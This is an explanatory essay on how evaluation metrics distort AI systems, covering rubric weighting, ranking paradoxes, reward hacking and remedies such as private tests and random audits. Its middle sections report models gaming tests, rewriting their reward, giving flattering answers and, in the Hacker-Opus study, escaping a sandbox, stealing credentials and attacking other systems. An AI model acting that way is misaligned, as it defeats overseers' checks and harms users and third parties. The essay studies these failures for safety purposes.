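
Experts can set the weights, but the scoring formula may change how much each criterion counts. Physicians gave each HealthBench criterion between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that every conversation counts equally in the final average, however many criteria it has. A criterion worth five points therefore decides half the score of a conversation with ten points available, but only a tenth of the score of one with 50. Points also offset one another, so several minor successes can make up for one serious omission. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to meet a minimum share of its criteria, and *OfficeTown* has a category for failures that make the work unusable. Such thresholds protect the essentials,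 but someone still has to set them.

### When the winner depends on the combination

Another way to avoid weights is to let the metrics vote. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this on older models and MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects. On formal logic, three metrics ranked three of the models as follows:

| Place | Accuracy | Response time | Length of answer |
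|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Second | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Third | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so no model beats both of the others. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics avoids circular rankings, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On a history test, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama-2, which was less accurate than both. Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered only Claude's speed rank, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude overall. Such reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects.

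The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can produce a consistent order for every possible set of rankings while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any one ranking from deciding everything, and comparing two options without regard to the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks and described a trade-off between the diversity of a benchmark's tasks and the stability of its ranking. Better metrics would not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the benchmark's breadth.

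Arrow's theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real metrics tend to follow patterns. If the models can be lined up so that each metric peaks at one point and falls away on both sides, majority voting gives a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tested. Developers can also avoid the theorem's limits by adding up scores instead of ranks, but then they need weights again.

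The choice of weights matters more when the metrics rank models differently. In *StoreBench* (2026), where AI agents run a shop, the standard score gives 70% of the weight to business results and 20% to reliability, and Gemini 3.8 Flash beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.552 to 0.538. With weights of 50% and 40%, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.619 to 0.608, although the top four models keep their places. The order of the top three in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) also depends on the weights. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, one alternative weighting produced a ranking that correlated at only 0.50 with the original. But *FinTrace* (2026) combined nine metrics of financial work in several ways, and the same three models always came top.

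Adding tasks to a benchmark doesn't necessarily make its ranking more reliable. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards. A lead counted as fragile if it was small compared with the variation between tasks, if the leader won on no more than 60% of tasks, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse it. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of leads were fragile. On MMLU, the rate was about the same with seven subjects as with 57. The two leaderboards for language models had some of the lowest rates, at 39% and 44%, and those for forecasting had the highest. So a broad benchmark can rank models at least as reliably as a specialised one.

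These comparisons all involve finished models. If the combined score is also the reward, training moves the model towards whatever is weighted most heavily. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on rubric scores and then compared their answers with a reference model's, correcting for length. The smallest won 16.7% of comparisons before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with the calculated ones. For the other two, the win rates were 3.8 and 2.7 points higher with the calculated weights than with equal weights.

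A general assistant also needs different weights for different requests, since a friendly tone matters more in a condolence letter than in a tax calculation. Yang and colleagues therefore calculate new weights for each prompt. They warn that in fields such as healthcare, the model that sets the weights may lack the knowledge needed to identify the important criteria.

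## Does the distortion grow as systems become more general?

New AI systems tend to be more general, more capable and more autonomous than old ones, so a change in distortion over time can't show which of these makes a metric fail. *Generality* is the range of tasks a system handles, *capability* is how well it does a given task, and *autonomy* is how much it does before a person checks the work. A chess program is very capable but does only one thing. A small language model will attempt almost any request but does most of them badly. A thermostat works unsupervised for years but does only one simple task.

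| Suspected cause | Distortion should grow when | While these stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | developers train one system for more kinds of task | skill at each task, supervision |
| Capability | a better system works towards the same faulty metric | range of tasks, supervision |
| Autonomy | the system does more before anyone checks | range of tasks, skill |

The formal argument from many tasks is about generality, but most of the experiments vary capability.

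### Larger agents on narrow tasks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: directing traffic, setting rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and compared each agent's score on the faulty reward with its score on the true one.

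In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents grew, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. One agent controlled a car joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all the cars, which stood in for short journeys. Small agents merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. Large agents stopped the car on the slip road. To use invented speeds, if ten cars would all drive at 20 metres per second after a merge, but nine could drive at 24 with the tenth stopped, then stopping it raises the average to 21.6 and earns a higher reward, although its passengers never arrive. Nobody could have predicted the switch by extending the trend from the smaller agents.

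The epidemic case is less clear-cut. Larger agents imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This policy counted as a failure only because the true reward also included the political damage from restricting people who could see no reason for it. In one version of *Riverraid*, which rewarded agents for surviving while shooting little, larger agents flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised their true score as well.

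Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as developers used more resources, which is a prediction about capability. Each of their agents did a single job, so the experiments do not test the effect of generality. They do show that a narrow system trained on a metric can fail badly.

### Why better models may cheat more, then less

Tests on language models have since given mixed results. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured how well models could spot a gap between the score and the intended task and explain how to exploit it. In the environment it used, models cheated visibly only above a certain size. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, models from three families all cheated at rates of about 45 to 50%. Versions trained to follow instructions were better at spotting exploits, though safety training could partly stop them from using those exploits.

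*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of coding problems, found the opposite trend among Anthropic's reasoning models, which cheated less as they became more capable. The trend held on both the 145 clear problems and the nine ambiguous ones, although nine is too few to show much. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models that handle images as well as text, larger models also exploited their reward less. Even in the best case, with 32 billion parameters, a better reward and clean data, the hacking rate was 11.9%.

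Both trends could come from the same cause. Suppose a model cheats only when it can't do a task properly but can find a way to cheat, and that it has each ability with probability *c*, independently of the other. The cheating rate is then *c*(1 − *c*). It is 9% when *c* is 10%, because the model can rarely find a way to cheat. It rises to 25% when *c* is 50%, then falls back to 9% when *c* is 90%, because the model can usually do the task properly.

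This is only an illustration, but it implies that for impossible tasks the rate is *c* and keeps rising, because no amount of ability provides an honest way to succeed. That fits the Hugging Face attack, in which capable agents mostly discussed tasks that no model had ever solved.

So capability alone is a poor predictor. Wang and colleagues expect smarter models to exploit their rewards more, and propose the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why. According to this hypothesis, developers reduce many human aims to a simple score that gives good and bad behaviour the same mark, then train hard on that score. This could well explain individual failures, but the expected trend is absent from several of these tests.

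Differences in training can matter more than size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety testing, cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review calls this result suggestive because it comes from one model family and one kind of task. It does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between different models.

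### When the work outgrows the tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of the job instead. It gave coding agents 30 programs to write, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000). The agents could see tests that checked features individually, but not a second set that checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check grouping records, while a hidden one might join two tables, group the result and then filter it. The written specification required all of this, so a program that followed it should pass both sets.

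Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark of questions in 57 subjects, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden pass rates, but even the strongest had some gap. The gap was much larger for bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap exceeded by only the worst tenth of runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, where at least one agent passed every visible test and no hidden one. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

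Zhao and colleagues suggest that the connections between features multiply much faster than the tests do. Wang and Huang predicted the same for agents with many tools, and *SpecBench* is an example. Its short programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and its long ones 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so tests per thousand lines fell from about ten to about one. But the benchmark's designers chose those numbers, so the result shows what can happen when tests don't keep up with the work and leaves open whether developers could have written enough of them.

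It also mixes two kinds of failure. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. Other agents built features that couldn't share data with each other, and they may have been unable to do better. Some of the advantage of stronger models is therefore likely to come from better engineering, not greater honesty.

Writing an operating system is still one kind of task, so the experiment varied length rather than generality. It is more relevant to autonomy, because developers can't read tens of thousands of lines of code and have to rely on the tests.

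### A habit that spreads between tasks

If generality itself makes the distortion worse, the most plausible reason is that a general-purpose system uses the same parameters for every task. A faulty reward in a traffic controller affects only traffic control, but a habit that a language model learns from a faulty coding test might affect its behaviour on any other task.

The early evidence for this came from artificial training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, although nobody had trained them to. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training against gaming did not eliminate it. According to the assessment, the main uncertainty is whether models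 would do this under natural conditions.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment with the coding tasks it used to train its real models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the AI Security Institute, reports that models that discovered how to cheat on those tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. Golechha and colleagues then studied the same effect outside a developer's own training process.

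In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger test. In *training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be exploitable. They think this plausibly resembles a real training run in which the developer made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, learned to cheat in those environments and did much worse things in others. In simulated hacking tests, it broke out of its isolated environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It also tampered with its own reward, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

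But Hacker-Opus seemed to behave well when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving would not have earned a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. Its misbehaviour spread to very different subjects, but only in situations where, as in training, there was a score to win. As a result, ordinary safety evaluations barely revealed that anything was wrong.

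This is good evidence that cheating in training can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere. It isn't a direct test of generality, because the model was equally general before and after that training. But a more general system can carry such a habit into more kinds of task, and broader training gives it more chances to acquire one. If each training environment independently had a 1% chance of containing an exploitable fault, a system trained in 80 environments would have a 55% chance of meeting at least one, and a system trained in 1,000 would almost certainly do so. Hacker-Opus doesn't show whether one faulty environment among 999 sound ones would be enough to cause such misbehaviour, because all 80 of its environments were exploitable.

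The spread may also depend on how developers present the task. Qi and colleagues recommend *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model in its training instructions that the exploit is allowed, as one way to limit the consequences of cheating they fail to prevent. If the model can use the exploit without disobeying anyone, it may not learn to disobey in general.

### Could a few metrics stand in for many?

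The argument from many tasks assumes that each quality needs its own metric. That may exaggerate the problem, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *SpecBench*, for example, a model's score on MMLU's general-knowledge questions gave some indication of how well its programs would pass hidden tests.

The research group Epoch AI uses this pattern to merge many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *s*, which reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. It chooses these numbers to fit the known scores by the rule

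expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took different tests can still be compared on the same scale if other models' results link those tests. If one number per model predicts most of the scores, much of the information in the benchmarks is redundant.

Suppose, for illustration, that every pair of qualities has a correlation of 0.7 across models, a figure that is assumed, not estimated. The average of five measured qualities would then have a correlation of 0.80 with any unmeasured quality. Measuring 50 would raise that only to 0.83. Under this assumption, developers could add purposes much faster than metrics and still predict unmeasured qualities almost as well.

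But this correlation between benchmark scores is the kind of regularity Goodhart warned about. Scores rise together partly because developers have improved models generally, with more data and computing power. Training hard on one benchmark needn't improve the others. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on more data from Chatbot Arena, for instance, its win rate on a similar test doubled, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A small set of metrics may therefore be enough to compare finished models but not to train them.

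More capable systems don't necessarily behave better. In Gray Swan's tests, cheating rates among current general-purpose models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%, so generality alone doesn't determine how much a system cheats. It may still have a smaller effect, but the comparison couldn't test for one because it included no narrow systems.

More capable models are better at working out what people mean, which could offset missing metrics. Zhao and colleagues believe this is partly why stronger models did better on their hidden tests. But a model that understands the intention may still ignore it, as o3 sometimes did in METR's evaluations.

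### Limiting autonomy

Proposed remedies differ according to which cause their supporters blame. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) blame the goal of building autonomous systems that outperform people, and the concentration of money and decisions in the few companies pursuing it. They don't target "artificial general intelligence" because many of them think the term is too poorly defined to oppose. They would rather fund a variety of tools that help people work together, and cite Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project as examples.

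Part of their case applies Goodhart's law to a whole field. If researchers judge a system by how well it replaces people, putting more money into the machine and involving fewer people both look like progress, whether or not anyone benefits. Much of their evidence is economic, such as the slowdown in productivity growth since the late 1990s. This evidence mostly predates the wide use of language models and can't show whether autonomous systems exploit their metrics more.

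Later events support the concern about autonomy, mainly because autonomy lets a model do more damage. A model that could only return text might have been just as inclined to cheat as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but it could not have broken into anyone's servers. Metrics can also distort models that take no actions, as when GPT-4o became sycophantic in ordinary conversations. Keeping people involved helps only if they can see what is wrong, and many of GPT-4o's users liked the flattery.

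When centralisation leads thousands of organisations to use the same model, they all get the same fault at once, and none of them has another model's answers for comparison. Using a variety of models makes faults easier to notice, even if each model is no better.

### Building narrower models

Daron Acemoglu, an economist who co-wrote that paper, made a more specific argument in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026), written after the Hugging Face attack. He calls current models "distorted intelligence". Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model at coding, then at legal work, then at advanced mathematics, and each time they change the parameters of the whole model. He suspects that the model overfits to each new metric and that this distorts its performance elsewhere in unforeseeable ways. He wants simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models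 confined to clearly defined domains. He says nobody can be sure that his explanation is right.

Hacker-Opus supports part of this, since training on faulty metrics also distorted the model's behaviour in other settings. But "overfitting" is the wrong word, because a model that overfits does well on its training tasks and fails to generalise to new ones, whereas Hacker-Opus's cheating did generalise.

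Acemoglu also predicts that such a model is "a brittle house of cards" that becomes more likely to collapse as people demand more from it (quoted in Gans, 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). The evidence from the past year is against this prediction. On the Remote Labor Index, which covers work from architecture to video, the best pass rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, while developers kept retraining general models on more tasks. Distorted behaviour is a real problem in some of these models, but there is no apparent general loss of ability.

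A narrow domain doesn't guarantee a sound metric either. Acemoglu's example is legal work, but Sahoo and Shenk's legal model had a narrow domain and a very simple metric, and it almost stopped answering questions. They had chosen a bad metric on purpose, so this doesn't show that a good one was impossible. However, the hospital algorithm that used cost as a measure of need was a commercial product with a single job. Legal work is also less narrow than it sounds, because a contract has to be accurate, enforceable and acceptable to both sides.

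Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which an employer benefits from separating easily measured work from the rest, gives Acemoglu's proposal better theoretical support. A developer with a separate programming model could train it hard on automatic tests without any risk to the model that gives medical advice. Acemoglu's more realistic alternative, specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities, would lose this benefit if they all ran on the same parameters, because training for one application could still affect the others. Such applications would limit what the model can do with a bad habit, but they wouldn't prevent it from developing one.

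Gans, also an economist, objects that confining AI to safe domains would discourage experiments and leave them to a few organisations, and that many present uses would never have appeared under such a rule. He would let people discover the distortions and then manage them, as they do when dealing with one another. That is reasonable when errors show up quickly and someone can reverse them, but less so for habits like those of Hacker-Opus, which ordinary evaluations missed.

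### Writing down values

OpenAI keeps the general model and tries to describe the goal better. In October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The company also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what someone wants. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes.

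This directly addresses the problem of the incomplete list, because "care" can apply to a request that nobody foresaw. Context can also help with weighting by giving the model clues about which qualities matter most to this user.

Someone still has to turn the written values into examples or scores to train the model. If the developer uses reinforcement learning, a grader has to judge how well each answer fits the values. As Wang and colleagues point out, using an AI grader moves the gap between score and goal without removing it, because the model learns to satisfy the grader's interpretation of the values. The model may also pick up the grader's blind spots. Written values can therefore help training cover many more situations, but the individual judgements may still be inaccurate.

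Accuracy matters most in hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version broadly similar to the old one but complains that many of its new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons. Such examples give little guidance on what to do when values conflict. They would also make a weak test. If 90% of the cases were obvious and 10% were hard, a model that got every obvious case right and guessed between two options on the hard ones would score 95% on average.

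OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, and is exploring new training methods to help them absorb its principles. The approach is a plausible way to use what capable models already understand, but whether it reduces distortion depends on those methods.

### The comparison that would decide it

There is now good experimental evidence that a more capable agent can exploit a faulty reward more than a weaker one, though it often exploits it less. Experiments also show that tests can hide very large failures if they don't grow with the work, and that a model that learns to cheat on some tasks can start cheating on others. None of these experiments varied generality while keeping everything else constant, so they don't establish that generality itself makes distortion worse, though the spread of cheating across tasks is a fairly good argument that it does.

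A developer could test whether generality makes the distortion worse by training one copy of a model on a single domain, such as contract law, and other copies on that domain plus nine or 99 more. Every copy would get the same amount of training on contracts, with the same metric, tools and supervision. Experts would then judge each copy's contracts on qualities that the metric left out, and testers would record how often each copy cheated. If the broader copies did worse on contracts, generality would be the likely cause. If they did better, perhaps because they had learned more about what people want, Acemoglu's case for narrow models would be much weaker.

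A second version of the experiment would keep the total number of metrics fixed as the number of domains grew. If distortion appeared only in this version, the cause would be each domain having fewer metrics, and developers could fix it by adding more. If it appeared in both versions, it would be harder to fix, because the tasks would be interfering with one another even when each had its own metric.

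The tests would have to be large, because reliably telling a cheating rate of 8% from one of 5% takes roughly 1,100 independent runs per copy. The developer would also need to repeat the training several times to be sure that the difference didn't come from one unlucky training run. That would be expensive with a leading model, but small open models would be enough for a first answer.

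## Which ways of measuring limit the distortion?

People who already depend on metrics can improve them without waiting for that experiment. Manheim catalogues ways to design metrics in academia, business, medicine and public policy, and most have a counterpart in AI evaluation. No design works against every kind of failure. For example, averaging several tests reduces how much luck contributes to a high score, but doesn't stop an exploit that works on all of them.

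### Checks before adopting a metric

Manheim's process starts with the system and the goal. Suppose one manager of a support centre wants the lowest cost and another wants the most satisfied customers. If they haven't agreed how much of one to give up for the other, any metric they choose will set that trade-off by accident. Manheim thinks a metric built on incompatible goals is often worse than none. He recommends structured discussion and, where the aims conflict, a compromise that everyone can accept. This takes time, so it suits important metrics better than minor ones.

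The designers should then work out what causes what. A teacher may notice that pupils who ask questions learn more, and decide to give marks for asking them. Pupils will then ask more questions, including ones that waste the class's time. The teacher might have foreseen this by writing down why questions and learning go together. If interest in the subject causes both, giving marks for questions does not increase that interest.

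Manheim calls the next check *pre-gaming*. Before adopting a metric, people imagine how somebody could raise it without serving the goal, then change the metric or add conditions to prevent that. Too many conditions can also do harm. A school that pays teachers for hours in the classroom discourages them from preparing lessons. If it also requires fixed hours of preparation, teachers can no longer choose what would help their own class most.

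Finally, the designers should set a date for reviewing the metric and decide what would trigger an earlier review. If a company rewards sales, for instance, a fall in repeat purchases may be an early sign that staff are pushing products on people who don't want them.

### Measuring more than one thing

If an education authority judges schools only on reading and arithmetic, it gives science, art and sport a weight of zero. *Diversification* means adding measures of what the existing ones leave out. Manheim argues that even a crude measure, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to cut art altogether. This is the most direct way to protect qualities that nobody rewards. But it takes more data, staff may find it harder to know what to focus on, and people can game each added metric too.

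*Aggregation* combines several measures into one number. It is most useful for reducing the effect of luck, because independent errors partly cancel out. It can also make gaming harder if raising one component tends to lower another.

A combined number can reverse a comparison, though. Suppose assistant A solves 90% of easy enquiries and 50% of hard ones, while assistant B solves 85% and 40%. If four-fifths of A's enquiries are hard and four-fifths of B's are easy, A solves 58% overall and B solves 76%. B looks much better even though A is better at both kinds. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and it is one reason Manheim gives for keeping some measures separate.

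Extra metrics also add little if they share a flaw. The table shows how closely an average of metrics would correlate with the goal if each metric's errors had the same variance as the goal.

| Metrics averaged | All errors separate | Half of each metric's error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 0.81 |

Two metrics with separate errors reach 0.82, and even an unlimited number of metrics with half-shared errors would get no higher. Deliberate gaming makes this worse, because people can exploit the shared flaw. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects doesn't help if they cheat in all of them. Similarly, three AI judges that all favour long answers are little better than one. A customer's own account, a payment record and an independent reader's verdict are more likely to go wrong in different ways.

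Thomas and Uminsky want to combine several metrics with qualitative accounts and involve the people the system affects, especially those it affects most. Qualitative accounts can reveal problems that no metric covers. For example, expert testers felt uneasy about the sycophantic GPT-4o, but OpenAI released it anyway. Such accounts are therefore useful only if people have agreed that they can delay a decision.

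The people affected by a metric often know things that an organisation has no incentive to record. For example, patients in England could have described waiting in an ambulance outside a hospital whose official waiting times looked good. But the people affected may disagree, and those who volunteer may not be typical. Asking them can show what to measure, but it doesn't settle how much each part should count.

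### Hiding or changing the target

*Secret metrics* work because people who don't know what counts can't aim at it. In an exam, for example, pupils know the subject but not the questions, so they have a reason to learn the subject and can't learn only the answers. If they didn't know the subject either, they would have nothing to work towards. Secrets also leak, because people work out what counts from who gets rewarded, and the officials who keep the secret may be under pressure to show good results. Manheim therefore thinks secret metrics work best when used once and then replaced.

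An organisation can also *choose the metric after the work is done* and discount any measure that people have obviously gamed. This gives managers a lot of freedom to reward whomever they already preferred. A safer version fixes a list of measures in advance and lets managers only drop some or change the weights. A third party could make those changes instead. The feedback still arrives late, which makes it less useful to people trying to improve.

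*Randomisation* leaves the choice of measures or weights to chance. This removes managers' discretion, but two people may receive different rewards for the same work. Random weights also match the goal less well than carefully chosen ones.

All three designs mainly address adversarial failure, and they can seem unfair because people find it hard to challenge a score if they don't know what went into it. Hiding only the sample avoids much of this problem. Tax law is public, for example, but taxpayers don't know whose returns the authorities will audit. An evaluator could publish the goal, the marking rules and the range of possible questions, choose the questions at random, and release them after the test so that others can check the marking.

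### Why uncertainty can improve effort

Economists have studied when it is useful to leave people unsure how they will be assessed. Suppose a support worker has eight hours and can answer six billing enquiries an hour or five technical ones. The company wants both kinds answered and pays the same bonus for each enquiry. The worker earns most by answering 48 billing enquiries and no technical ones.

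The company could pay more for technical enquiries, but it may not know which kind each worker finds easier. Instead, it could announce that a coin toss at the end of the day will decide which kind earns the bonus. A worker who answers only billing enquiries then has an even chance of earning no bonus. If the worker dislikes risk enough to care about percentage changes in the bonus (logarithmic utility), the best plan is to spend four hours on each kind, producing 24 billing answers and 20 technical ones. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer have shown that opaque schemes of this kind can work better than the best transparent scheme when workers know more than the employer about which task is easier, dislike risk, and do work in which every task matters.

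A worker who cared only about the average bonus would still answer only billing enquiries, because they earn 24 payments on average and technical work earns 20. Standard reinforcement learning likewise pushes a model towards the highest average reward, so tossing a coin to choose between two metrics trains it towards much the same behaviour as averaging them. The coin toss avoids having to run both metrics, but it doesn't train the model to hedge. Random tests should do more to change the behaviour of the people who build and sell models, because they may fear being caught out.

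### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Another approach keeps the metric public but relies on it less. Suppose a buyer estimates each model's quality from its benchmark score. All figures are distances from the average, and quality has a variance of 1. Developers inflate their scores more when buyers pay more attention to them, and some are better at it than others:

score = quality + *w* × gaming ability

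estimate = *w* × score

Here *w* is the weight the buyer gives the score. If gaming ability also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality, the average squared error of the estimate is

(1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴

The first term is the information the buyer wastes by discounting the score, and the second is the damage from gaming.

| Weight on the score (*w*) | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
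| 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

Taking scores at face value is as bad as ignoring them. A buyer who treated the amount of gaming as fixed, and kept recalculating the statistically best weight to give the scores, would settle on 0.68. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, because reducing the weight also gives developers less reason to inflate their scores. The economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik show more generally that a decision-maker should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than would be best on statistical grounds alone.

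The buyer's commitment to a weight of 0.59 is hard to keep, because once developers have responded to it, their scores contain less gaming and a weight of 0.74 would give the best estimate from those scores. If developers expect the buyer to switch to 0.74, they will inflate their scores more. A published rule that is difficult to change can help.

### Judgement, limits and doing without a metric

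Manheim calls human ratings *soft metrics*. They can catch both shortcuts and missing qualities. For example, programmers who rate one another's work can penalise quick but sloppy code that would score well on a count of finished tasks. But rating takes up skilled people's time, and raters may reward flattery or mark down rivals when only some of them can win.

Discretion also allows bias, and formulas tended to beat experts in the comparison described earlier. Organisations can reduce the bias by having several people judge the same work separately, without knowing whose it is. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right about 90% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it is right only 80% of the time.

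*Limiting maximisation* means setting a level that is good enough and giving no credit beyond it. A sales bonus for reaching a fixed number is less likely to make staff pester customers than a payment for every sale. This approach remedies extremal failure. In Gans's example of a model with three possible answers, selecting the highest reward from ever more samples eventually produced mostly bad answers. If the developer instead takes the first answer with a reward of at least 0.6, the best answer and the rare bad one appear in their original proportions of 49 to 2. The average quality is then 0.88, compared with at most 0.844 from selecting the highest reward.

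A badly placed limit does much worse. If the developer required a reward of 0.63, only the bad answer would qualify and quality would be 0.4. People may also stop improving once they reach the limit, or treat a maximum as a target. Manheim repeats a safety specialist's example of the latter. After regulators capped airline crews' duty hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible, so crews may have ended up working longer than before.

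Sometimes the best choice is not to measure, or to measure without attaching rewards. Manheim cites studies of civil services in which giving staff autonomy worked better than closely monitoring them. A company can also use performance figures to find mentors for struggling colleagues rather than to set bonuses. These approaches reduce the pressure on the metric, as a weaker incentive does, but they leave the organisation with less knowledge or less influence.

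Figures collected for information are sometimes later used to judge performance. British schools adopted a phonics check to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

### Protecting AI benchmarks

A *private test set*, like the one behind the Remote Labor Index, is a secret metric. Developers can't easily train a model on the answers, but each published score gives them some information about what scores well. Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops inflated scores much more when they reused a small set of questions than a large one. A secret test therefore needs many questions and a limit on how often each developer can take it.

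Evaluators can also choose the metric afterwards, by *writing new questions* once a developer has finished training a model. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 questions to match GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models showed little difference. This suggests that familiarity with the original questions had inflated some scores but couldn't account for most of what the best models could do. Other benchmarks collect new problems continuously, so that testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its release. But scores from different dates are hard to compare unless some questions stay the same.

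*Random audits* can estimate how much cheating the usual checks miss. Suppose software flags 50 of 10,000 test runs as cheating, and people read 200 randomly chosen runs that it did not flag and find two more cases. That suggests about 100 missed cases among the 9,950 unflagged runs, twice as many as the software found. Because the estimate rests on only two cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 350.

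Developers may also have prepared their models for a test to different degrees, so an evaluator can *give every model the same practice* by training each one on the same set of questions like those in the test. In 2024, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt tried this with models whose parameters were public. Newer models had scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older ones trained with the same amount of computing power. Most of that advantage disappeared after equal practice, which means that much of the apparent progress had come from preparation for that kind of question.

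Giving every model the same practice before a test reduces differences in familiarity, but evaluators can do this only if they can train the models, which the developers of leading commercial models may not allow. The scores also measure what a model could do after practice, while customers use the model as sold.

### Governing by inquiry

In an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that better tests alone will not be enough. They compare AI evaluation with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers designed software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. They want "oversight as inquiry", in which regulators keep asking whether the tests still measure what people care about, because regulators who only replace each failed test with a harder one will always be catching up.

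Their proposal has three parts. *Reflexive oversight* specifies a process instead of a number. A platform that currently maximises engagement would regularly bring together engineers, outside researchers and affected users to ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. *Metrics pluralism* keeps measures of different qualities separate, so that a gain in accuracy can't hide a loss in fairness. *Learning from metric decay* means that when a benchmark stops working, an oversight body would investigate why before replacing it. Warning signs include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, very similar scores among the leading models, and test results that improve while results in real use don't.

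Gasser and colleagues propose independent reviews, several evaluators with different incentives, and *sunset clauses*, under which a benchmark becomes invalid unless somebody checks it again by a set date. They would also create evaluation bodies whose main job is to examine the tests themselves. A similar practice already exists under American guidance on medical devices that use AI, where companies describe in advance how they expect to change a device after release and how they will check each change.

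The sunset clause is the most practical of these ideas, because it forces a review even if nobody has complained. The case for it holds even though the essay's stronger claim, that every metric decays under enough pressure, is false. A count of planted trees, for example, can remain reliable as long as somebody inspects the trees.

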